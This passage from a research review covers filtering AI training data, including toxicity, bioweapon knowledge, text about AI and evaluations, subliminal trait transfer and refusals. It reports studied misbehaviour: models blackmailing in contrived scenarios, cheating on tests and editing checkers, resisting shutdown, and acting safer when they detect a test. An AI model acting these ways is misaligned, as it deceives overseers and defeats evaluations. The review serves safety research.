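The benefit depended on how much 4chan text was in the training data and on the method of correction. After steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10 per cent 4chan text and rose again beyond that. Preference training also worked better on the 10 per cent model, which then scored 27.5 for toxicity on ToxiGen, against 38.9 for the clean model. After supervised fine-tuning, the two models scored almost the same (37.6 and 39.3). Li and colleagues also attacked strongly steered versions of both models with 200 prompts designed to force harmful answers. The clean model gave way to 46 per cent of the attacks and the 10 per cent model to 38.5 per cent, a gap of 15 prompts that could be chance.

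These results favour keeping some toxic text if the developer controls how people use the model. Without steering, the 4chan version is more toxic, and anyone who downloads the weights can run it that way.

### Why medicine is easier to recognise than an insult

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested removing a whole subject from training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It compared three methods on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Document filtering drops every page that a classifier judges to be medical. Loss masking keeps the page but doesn't train the model to predict its medical tokens. Token removal replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

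Removing tokens worked far better than removing whole documents. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document removal, the fraction was about 1/30. This is partly because medical sentences often appear in documents about something else, which a document filter must keep or remove entirely.

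The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text. A probe on their activations did only slightly worse than one on an unfiltered model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The researchers then trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, and tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, and barely more ordinary ones. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering learned the task badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

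The paper's explanation is that a filtered model only has to detect unfamiliar words to refuse a question. A question about catheters, for example, contains tokens the model has rarely or never learned to predict. Toxicity is different because the words are familiar. A remark such as "people like that always end up here" could express contempt for a neighbourhood or affection for a café, and a model must have been trained on both uses to tell them apart.

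A further test supports this account. The researchers fitted probes to the filtered models to separate neurology papers from infectious disease papers, and the probes performed poorly, although the models could still identify both as medical. Identifying the general topic is enough for a refusal, but a monitor usually has to make finer distinctions, such as whether an agent deleted a log to save disk space or to hide a mistake.

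In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest that filtering works against *knowledge*, meaning precise facts that come from a small share of documents. They doubt that it works against *propensities*, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, because a model can show these without knowing anything in particular. They call this speculation, but it fits the results so far, including their own finding that another team's model, trained on text filtered for harm, was not consistently harder to corrupt by later fine-tuning.

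### What filtering achieves against dangerous knowledge

Researchers at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they scored documents with a classifier, removed those above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the relative reduction is

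(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33,

or a third of what the model knew beyond guessing. Scores for general knowledge, science, code, prose and mathematics did not drop significantly at the chosen threshold. But the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing to begin with, so the experiment says little about how much a filter would take from a model with expert knowledge.

A filter's accuracy on test documents is a poor guide to its effect on a model. Of six classification methods, a large model with written instructions about what to flag was the most accurate on artificial test documents. But when the team used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without filtering. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

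O'Brien and colleagues filtered more aggressively and tested how long the effect lasted. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. To build a blocklist, they used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 papers on biology relevant to biological weapons. The strict version of the filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. A milder version passed the documents flagged in the final stage to a classifier, which rejected only 4.96 per cent of all documents in that stage and so classified nearly half of the flagged ones as harmless.

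The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. To test whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the relevant papers, for up to 10,000 steps. The models' knowledge stayed well below the unfiltered model's, whereas a few hundred steps are often enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also undid one such safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps still takes little computation, and that an attacker's main difficulty may be finding good training material.

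The protection failed when the researchers supplied the knowledge in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular paper. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. An agent that can search the web could find such an abstract itself. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its processing of dangerous subjects, blocked these answers. However, no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

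This weakness is also useful for oversight. If a filtered model can work with facts it reads in a prompt, a reviewer can supply those facts when a task calls for them. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that trusted users could get access to a database that the developer withholds from everyone else.

### Text about AI systems

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers might also filter out papers that describe effective strategies for deception, sabotage or reward hacking. A model might then be less able and less inclined to use such strategies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on a model's inclinations, using a much broader filter.

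They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The unfiltered version was trained on ordinary web text, including text about AI. For the filtered version, they used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI, as well as unflattering mentions of other intelligent machines and non-human minds, such as HAL 9000 from the film *2001*. This removed 9.3 per cent of the main pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining documents. The other two versions were trained on the unfiltered text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One version's artificial documents showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well. These documents included news stories, research papers, lectures and science fiction.

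The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or deceive its developers. Some questions came from articles and podcasts, and the artificial documents covered similar situations. The other questions were based on textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

| Version | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
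|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, and adding good examples helped a lot more. The improvement carried over to the textbook questions, so the model had not just memorised answers to particular scenarios. A model trained with both did about as well as one trained with the good examples alone. If that holds for larger models, a developer could get most of the benefit without discarding any text about AI.

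The evidence that stories about misaligned AI make models misaligned is weaker. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to chance, and the extra documents made no difference on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model per condition, because each run took about 20,000 hours of high-end processor time. The large gaps in the table are unlikely to be due to random variation between runs, but the six-point gap might be.

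They then gave all four versions the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI now did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues think this may be because a model with a clear concept of the bad behaviour is easier to train away from it, as Li and colleagues proposed for toxicity. When the stories came only near the end of pretraining, however, some of the harm lasted through the later training. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that filtering fine-tuning data often leaves the unwanted trait in place, so developers can't count on it as a substitute for filtering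 pretraining data.

Tice and colleagues worry that the filtered model probably lacks knowledge of how deceptive behaviour could do harm, because its training data included almost nothing about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The documents about well-behaved AI, by contrast, often show a system considering the bad option and explaining why it rejects it. The worry is plausible, but their test does not address it. It measures whether a model chooses the better of two actions, and the filtered model could do that well but still be poor at noticing deception in another model's log.

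### Hiding the tests from the model

Other text about AI describes how developers will examine a model. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, posted on 26 November 2026, Cam (2026) argues for filtering out details of specific training environments, evaluations and oversight methods before pretraining any model that might be dangerous. Cam works at Geodesic Research, which produced the *Alignment Pretraining* study. The proposed filter is much narrower than the blocklist in that study, which removed most discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues had already allowed for an exception of this kind, because a detailed account of how developers monitor reasoning could help a model work out when they are reading its own.

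Suppose a model has learned to falsify results when it predicts that nobody will check. Its developer tests it with a task in an imaginary company where falsifying would be easy. If the training data included a paper about that test, down to the company's name, the model may recognise the test and behave well. Filtering out the paper makes the model more likely to falsify the results during the test, so here the filter preserves evidence of the problem. Some people would remove discussion of consciousness for a similar reason, so that a model's statements about its own experience are more informative.

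Cam is confident that such filtering would be somewhat useful, but says the reasons are based heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Experiments are under way at Geodesic. Until there are results, the proposal rests on argument, though two other pieces of work bear on its premises.

Some current models change their behaviour when told that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very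 tentative. The result also depends on a line in the prompt, which no pretraining filter could remove.

The second premise is that a model can learn from documents how to do well in tests. Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, fine-tuned three models on about 106 million tokens of artificial text about typical features of evaluations, such as ethical dilemmas, conflicting goals and placeholder names. The text contained no actual test questions. On a benchmark for agents, the share of harmful requests that one model, Nemotron, refused rose from 9.7 to 30.7 per cent. On another benchmark, its rate of harmful actions fell from 39.7 to 2.8 per cent. Scores also improved on answers in which the model never mentioned being tested, so a reviewer searching the reasoning for such remarks would miss the effect.

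The results were less consistent than the title suggests. A second model, GLM 4.7 Flash, refused fewer harmful requests on two of the benchmarks. Its rate of harmful actions fell from 18.7 to 8.3 per cent, but fine-tuning on random web pages lowered it about as much, to 8.0 per cent. Another possible explanation for the gains is that text about ethical dilemmas and harmful requests makes a model more careful everywhere, in tests and in real use. Safety benchmark scores alone cannot separate the two explanations. Researchers would have to compare the same models on ordinary work that gives no hint of a test.

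Deckenbach and colleagues recommend filtering documents on evaluation methods from pretraining data, among other measures, but their experiment added such documents to finished models and did not test leaving them out from the start. The distinction that O'Brien and colleagues draw suggests that a filter might work for precise facts found in a small number of documents, such as the name of a test, the wording of its scenarios and the layout of its files. These facts are much like those in the papers on dangerous biology. The general sense that a situation looks staged may come from novels, exam questions and many other sources that no filter would remove. An agent with web access can also look up during a task what it never learned in pretraining.

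### Training the monitor and the model it watches

The argument for keeping harmful text and the argument for removing text about oversight are partly about different models. The first is that a model needs harmful text in training to recognise and avoid harm, and the second is that a model might use text about oversight to avoid detection. A developer can accept both if it trains the monitor and the model being monitored on different data.

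*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a forum post, proposes roughly this division, removing documents about how models work internally and about techniques for detecting misaligned ones. Developers also want AI systems to help with safety research, which requires the same knowledge, so the post suggests that they could first screen the filtered model for safety, and only then fine-tune a copy on the research while watching it closely.

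It is uncertain whether late training can make up for leaving this text out. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on labelled toxic text, but the models pretrained on filtered data were still worse at recognising it. The resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured is also a drawback here, because a model that relearns slowly from 305 million tokens of an attacker's text may learn just as slowly from the developer's. However, Tice and colleagues substantially changed which actions their models chose by using about 500 million tokens of artificial documents in the last 1 per cent of training. Their result doesn't show whether such training would also help a monitor tell deception from an honest mistake.

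For now, it is safer to build the monitor from a model trained on unfiltered text. This costs less than it might seem, because the developer can train a small model for the purpose or keep using an older unfiltered one. It also carries less risk than leaving the same text in the training data of the model being monitored, as long as the monitor has no tools and no influence over training. The developer would still have to test the monitor itself for misaligned behaviour.

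*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a more ambitious version planned at the research organisation Transluce. The plan is to train a monitor on a large collection of experiments about one "subject model", then on oversight tasks with answers that software can verify, and finally to answer a reviewer's questions in plain language, such as whether the subject model has an aim it would not admit to. The plan has no results yet. If it works, the experiments would be excellent training data for the monitor, but they should be kept out of the subject model's training data.

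Developers also need a model that knows about harm when they build the filters. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on harmful examples written by a version of Claude that lacked the usual refusals. O'Brien and colleagues relied on a model to pick out the key terms in papers about dangerous biology. A company that filtered every model's training data equally well would eventually have no model that could do this work, unless it kept an old one or borrowed somebody else's.

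The effect of this filtering on a monitor can be measured. Tice and colleagues have released filtered and unfiltered models that differ mainly in the text about AI in their training data. A team could fine-tune both on the same few thousand labelled agent logs, then compare how many cases of deception each detects in logs from new tasks, at the same false-alarm rate. The models are small, so finding no difference would not rule one out in larger models. If the unfiltered model detected clearly more, that would be a good reason to store the text filtered out of the watched model's data and train the monitor on it.

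## Does filtering bad examples out of fine-tuning data remove the behaviour?

When a fine-tuned model picks up a bad habit, deleting the training examples that show it and training again sometimes removes it. This is practical because a classifier can check every fine-tuning example and people can read many of them. But sometimes the habit survives, even though nobody can find a clear example of it in the remaining data. The failures that Engels and Nanda described come from a June 2026 study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The study also tries to explain them.

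The team concentrated on SFT because pretraining and SFT together seem to produce most of the traits that matter for safety in Gemini. For a companion post, Google DeepMind researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT. The resulting models scored much like the production models on tests that included moral dilemmas, harmful requests and a coding task with an opportunity to cheat. The researchers do not extend this claim to other model families.

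### Three traits and two pipelines

The study follows three traits that Gemini shows after SFT and some other models do not:

- **Negative emotion.** Testers repeatedly tell the model that it is wrong, and a second model rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. (Other researchers have used DPO to reduce similar distress in Gemma, Google's family of open models.)
- **Date confusion.** The model doubts that the year is really 2026. The test consists of 800 requests to summarise documents from that year.
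- **Blackmail.** In a highly contrived scenario, the model has an opportunity to blackmail somebody, and the score is the share of rollouts in which it does so.

To trace these traits, the team compared Gemini's pipeline with that of Olmo 3, whose finished model does not show them. They drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and collected several sets of answers to them. One set was Olmo's original training answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote another set, and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, wrote one each. The team then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set. A model that writes training answers is a *teacher*, and the model that learns from them is its *student*.

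The student showed date confusion and blackmail when fine-tuned on Gemini's answers, but largely did not when fine-tuned on Olmo's answers to the same prompts. The students of Kimi and GLM also tended to score high or low where their teachers did. Since the prompts and the starting model were the same each time, the answers must account for most of the difference.

Olmo's clean record on blackmail is weak evidence that it would not act on an opportunity, because it hardly ever detected one. But Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's answers detected the opportunity only slightly less often than the other student models did, and was the least likely to act on it. Changing the training answers therefore affected whether the model acted on the opportunity as well as whether it detected it.

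Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's own SFT data to Olmo's prompts. With Olmo's prompts, the choice of teacher made little difference. Gemini's own data may contain prompts that provoke frustrated answers, or may not make clear how the model should respond to repeated criticism. The team did not investigate further.

### Dropping an answer or replacing it

The next experiments tried to find which training answers caused the behaviour. A model identified 734 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and 540 for which either answer involved roleplay. The team could then drop a subset, as an ordinary filter would, or keep its prompts and replace one teacher's answers with the other's. The table gives the results for date confusion.

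| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present |
| Dropped | Gemini | Almost unchanged |
| Olmo | Gemini | Removed |
| Olmo | Olmo | Largely absent |
| Dropped | Olmo | Almost unchanged |
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |

Replacing about 7 per cent of the answers removed the trait, while dropping the prompts for those answers had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 roleplay prompts. The researchers suggest that Gemini blackmails in the test because it readily plays a role, and that a student model that learns to role-play as readily also learns to blackmail.

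A simple rule fits the date results. If the training data include answers about dates, the student handles dates as those answers do. Otherwise, it handles dates as the teacher that wrote the other answers would. The rule also fits another set of runs, in which the team chose at random between Gemini's and Olmo's answer for each prompt, and date confusion rose smoothly with the share of answers from Gemini. But the rule doesn't explain how answers on other subjects could pass on Gemini's date confusion.

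Blackmail was harder to trace to particular examples. Almost every subset the team tried affected it, including 89 prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix that at least one of the two models had refused to answer. These prompts made up less than 1 per cent of the data, yet using Gemini's answers for them and Olmo's for the rest increased blackmail. A developer who stopped after finding the roleplay examples would have missed other ways the student could acquire the trait.

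Replacing a flagged answer is a stronger treatment than dropping the example. Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a report from March 2026, and Gemini's answer begins by calling the date fictional. Dropping the example removes one expression of doubt, but replacing the answer with a plain summary also shows the student what to do instead. This gives developers a reason to replace flagged answers if they have a model without the trait to write new ones, though that model may introduce traits of its own.

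The researchers call their results preliminary. They trained students mainly from one model family, guessed which subsets might matter, and used a small sample of another developer's prompts in place of Gemini's full SFT data. They have not tested whether replacement works equally well on that full mixture.

### Why might a trait survive?

The study considers seven explanations and finds evidence against several, at least for date confusion and blackmail. Pretraining alone cannot have determined these two traits, because the same pretrained model showed them after training on one set of answers but not another. Gemini's SFT prompts are not necessary, since Olmo's prompts with Gemini's answers were enough to produce them. For negative emotion, both pretraining and the prompts may still matter. After training on the same Olmo data, Olmo's base model showed much less negative emotion than Gemini's.

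Two explanations remain plausible. One is that the filter misses mild examples. An answer that adds "assuming this date is correct" may look harmless, but hundreds like it could teach the student a stronger form of the same doubt. The other is the *persona selection model*, the idea that a model in training infers what sort of assistant would have written all its training answers. If thousands of the remaining answers still fit an assistant that doubts dates, deleting the explicit cases changes little.

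The differences in how the three traits responded count against the simplest version of the persona idea, in which students learn a single quality of "Gemini-ness" that brings all of Gemini's traits with it. Beyond that, the team could not separate the effects of persona selection from those of mild examples, and it has not identified which answers carry a trait past the filter.

They also considered *subliminal learning*, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to it. They regard their results as evidence against this explanation, because the effect usually needs a shared starting point, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The students also didn't simply copy their teachers, since they were less confused about dates but more prone to blackmail. Even so, when teacher and student do share a starting point, subliminal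 learning means that a content filter can't guarantee a trait won't pass between them.

### Traits in data that never mentions them

Cloud and others first described subliminal learning in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait, then trained a student, which was a copy of the original model, on what was left. According to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers also passed on misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

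Cloud and others also proved that one sufficiently small training step on a teacher's output moves a student towards that teacher, whatever the output is about, if the two started from the same weights. A simplified calculation shows why. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + d, where d is a small change. For a given input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by about ηJᵀJd. The part of this change that points along d has the sign of

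d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²,

which is never negative. The input affects how far the student moves towards the teacher, but cannot reverse the direction. With different starting weights, the same J no longer describes both models and the argument fails. It also covers only one small step, so it does not guarantee that a visible trait will appear after full training.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, compared a model's average activations with and without an instruction to love an animal, and took the difference as the teacher's direction. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Resetting the student's activations along its learned direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the trait. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the teacher's direction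 to a model's activations produced no preference, and subliminal learning also failed.

Because numbers are unusual training data, Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and then to paraphrase sentences about subjects such as microscopes. They discarded every paraphrase that a second model scored at 0.95 or lower for faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and used a keyword filter to remove references to the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model that hadn't been given the instruction to love an animal.

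The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1. The increase was under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and was not statistically significant for owls. In another test, the teachers paraphrased insults to their favourite animals, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points and for eagles by 12.8. A reviewer reading the data would have predicted the opposite effect, if any. But the strong results come from two animals out of five and a single model.

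*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) examines a more worrying trait, an agent's preference for destructive actions such as deleting data. After a keyword filter, a language model checked 1,200 logs and removed one. This extra check brought no measurable benefit. The average rate of transfer was 41.8 per cent with it and 35.5 per cent without it, and the rise is probably noise, since removing that one log raised one student's rate from 8.8 to 27.8 per cent. However, students did not inherit the habit from a teacher that had learned to be destructive only after a trigger phrase.

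A trait can also last through several generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three teacher models to prefer owls, then trained a chain of ten students from each. Every student was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on numbers generated by the model before it. The teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 55.6 per cent, the tenth in 21.1 per cent, and the untrained model in none. Two of the three teachers were chosen because more of their output passed the filter, so a typical chain might lose the trait faster.

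### How far do these results reach?

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on this method. Vo and colleagues report that the effect disappeared in that paper's experiments when training changed all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found it only with LoRA, although a weaker shift in activations sometimes remained without LoRA. A developer who trains all of a model's weights may therefore face less risk from number sequences.

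Number sequences also rarely pass a trait between model families. Blank and colleagues found that a direction from one model helped predict that model's own trait-influenced numbers, but directions from Olmo made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. This limit may not hold for ordinary text. Vo and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and others (2026) in which natural language carried a trait between different architectures. In Google DeepMind's study, the date confusion passed between models with different starting weights. The answers in that study covered many subjects, so students may have learned from their meaning as well as from hidden patterns.

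### Can software find the responsible examples?

If reading the data fails, a team can instead estimate how each example affected the model. *Data attribution* does this with gradients, which show how a model's weights would have to change to make a piece of text more likely. A standard estimate of the influence of a training example z on a test answer q is

influence(z, q) = g_zᵀ H⁻¹ g_q,

where g_z and g_q are the gradients for the two texts and H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. With the sign arranged so that a high score means z made q more likely, a filter can drop the highest-scoring examples without looking at what they are about.

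In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on three open models, with three animals for each model. They ranked the training data by score and trained separate students on the top and bottom tenths. They then divided the difference in animal preference between these students by the full effect of subliminal learning, which is the difference between a fully trained student and the original model. A result of 1 means the two differences are equal, and 0 means the ranking does not separate the data at all.

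The best method, EK-FAC, which approximates the formula above, scored between 0.25 and 1.30 when it ranked individual tokens. When it ranked whole examples, three of the nine results were indistinguishable from zero. On the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, dogs were the only case in which any method usefully ranked whole examples. Averaging over an example probably dilutes a signal that sits in a few tokens. Cleaning SFT data usually means dropping whole examples, and attribution is least dependable at that level.

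Token rankings worked better still when they used *divergence tokens*, the places where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Finding these tokens requires training the alternative teachers, and attribution requires test answers that show the trait, so both methods are most useful to an investigator who already knows what to look for.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to find a trait that nobody has named. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets on different tasks, all from the same suspect teacher. It fine-tunes a copy of the base model on each and records the change in weights. Skills should appear strongly in some of these changes and weakly in others, while a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should appear about equally in all of them. If Δ̄ is the average change and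 S the matrix of how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / |S⁻¹Δ̄|.

Suppose the weight changes from three datasets contain a trait at strengths 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1, and a skill at strengths 1, 5 and 9. The skill is five times as strong on average. The two strengths are uncorrelated in this example, so applying S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance. This gives 1.0/0.02 = 50 for the trait and 5/10.7 ≈ 0.47 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely in the trait's direction.

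Egan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, including number sequences, code and news summaries. For each task, they computed the direction from the other nine. Subtracting it from the student's weight change removed the animal preference with little loss of performance. Subtracting several times the amount needed made the model mention the animal even when asked about unrelated things, such as the capital of France. An investigator could therefore discover the trait without guessing it first.

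So far the method has worked on animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA. It always returns a direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so somebody still has to interpret the result. It may also miss behaviour that appears only under particular conditions.

### Honest answers that increase cheating

Filters for reward hacking usually check the final result of a rollout. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 forum post, describes an experiment in which a model trained only on rollouts with honest results still learned to cheat more. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test. To pass all the tests, the model had to write a special case for the incorrect one, and an added instruction encouraged it to do so. It cheated in 28 per cent of its attempts.

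The researchers generated ten attempts per problem using prompts that included an instruction to cheat. They selected honest attempts, had a language model check them for cheating, and searched by hand, which found two or three cheats the checker had missed. This left 146 honest solutions. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions with the instruction removed from the prompts. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated significantly more often than before training. When they kept the instruction in the training prompts, cheating fell.

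The likely cause is the reasoning before the answers. In half of the reasoning traces, the model mentioned the tests; in 32 per cent it stated an aim to pass them, and in 20 per cent it pointed out that one was wrong. In one trace, it considered adding a workaround for the incorrect tests before settling on the correct logic. With the instruction removed, the student learned to think about such workarounds unprompted and sometimes used one.

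The same 146 solutions also increased cheating in GPT-4o. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheating fell, but by less than when the training prompts kept the instruction. These results make a purely subliminal explanation unlikely, though both effects may have influenced GPT-4o-mini. The researchers did not run the most direct test, which would have been to train a student on the answers without the reasoning. They also doubt that this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today. But the experiment shows that a filter can label every outcome correctly and still leave harmful material in the data.

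### When removing examples works

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) report a clear success in *Countdown-Code*. The model's task is to combine given numbers into a sum that reaches a target, but it can cheat by editing the problem or the program that checks the answer. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check, as many developers would. This ordinary quality filter removed honest failures but kept successful cheats, which made up about 1.2 per cent of the remaining solutions (fewer than 200).

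After SFT on this set, the models in the comparison almost never cheated, so a test at that point would have found little. During RL, several learned to cheat within 100 steps, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated in 96 per cent of its final test answers. The researchers then removed every example of cheating from the SFT data and repeated the training. Cheating stayed near zero throughout RL, and the model solved about 78 per cent of problems properly, the best result of any remedy they tried.

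This filter had an advantage over most because simple arithmetic shows whether a solution is right. Cheating here is also a distinct act, such as rewriting the checker, whereas doubt about a date can be expressed in many subtle ways. Even so, clean SFT data did not guarantee that a model wouldn't cheat. Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into RL, without this SFT stage, and two learned to cheat on their own.

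Leaving out a whole source of data can also reduce unwanted behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studies models that contradict true statements. A model trained without the coconot dataset did this less often and still rejected more than 90 per cent of false statements.

Anthropic similarly trained its commercial model Claude Opus 4.8 without a part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and resistance to hostile agents, after finding that this part had contributed to dishonesty, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports markedly better honesty in agent tasks but somewhat less resistance to instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that the omission probably caused the loss of resistance. Other parts of the training may also have changed, so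 comparing the two versions cannot isolate the effect of the omitted data.

### What a clean dataset tells a reviewer

A reviewer who reads a dataset and finds nothing wrong has learned rather little about how a model trained on it will behave. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine learning researchers small fine-tuning datasets and asked which of eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 whose answers counted were right in 63 per cent of trials. Guessing would have been right in 50 per cent, because many of the datasets caused several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model, was right in 86 per cent, partly because it often chose resistance to shutdown, which two-thirds of the datasets caused.

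These datasets came from a collection chosen for its unexpected effects, so people would probably do better on ordinary data. The collection still shows that inspection can miss such effects. It also suggests that teams should have a model read the data alongside human reviewers, and should test the trained model for behaviour with no obvious connection to its training examples.

Deleting the flagged examples can make the problem harder to trace. Suppose a team finds several hundred answers that express doubt about the date, deletes them and keeps no copy, but the trained model still produces such answers. To repeat Google DeepMind's replacement experiment, the team would need the deleted prompts, because giving those prompts different answers removes the trait. It would also need the deleted answers to compare the obvious examples with the faint ones that remain. From the clean dataset,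 the team might wrongly conclude that the trait came from pretraining and look for the cause there.

Which teacher model wrote an answer is as important as the text. STIFLE works only if a team can group its data by teacher, and a replacement experiment needs a teacher without the trait. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking where data came from and testing the teacher directly may still work where content filters fail. A discard log for SFT should therefore record which model wrote each answer and under what instructions. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, the deleted instruction to cheat was the best clue to why honest solutions had a bad effect.

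Testing the teacher can also miss the trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, their tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls entirely, but the students' activations still showed a shift towards the owl-loving teachers on every test prompt. A team that tested such a model only without the system prompt could approve it as a teacher and pass the trait on to the next model.

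## What do refusals reveal, and what is lost when they are removed?

A student model copies its teacher's refusals, and developers often want to remove them. Some refusals are mistakes, such as declining to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. Others follow safety rules that suited the teacher's product but not the student's. But refusals can also contain descriptions of a model's limits, objections to an instruction or requests to stop, and a rule that deletes refusals usually deletes these too.

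### Why developers remove refusals

A small number of refusals in the training data can change a model a great deal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse too much, cites Bianchi and others (2023), who found that making about 5 per cent of the training pairs refusals of harmful requests is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95 per cent of such requests. Mistaken refusals may spread just as easily. Training on refusals can also change other behaviour, as when the 89 refusal prompts shifted blackmail rates in Google DeepMind's experiments.

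In 2023, many open models inherited refusals from ChatGPT because their developers had trained them on its answers. In *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford gave his reasons for removing these refusals. He accepted that a popular public chatbot should decline dangerous requests, but argued that novelists need to write about evil characters, that curiosity is legal, and that people should control the software on their own computers. He also argued that developers who want to teach a model different rules should start from one without the old ones.

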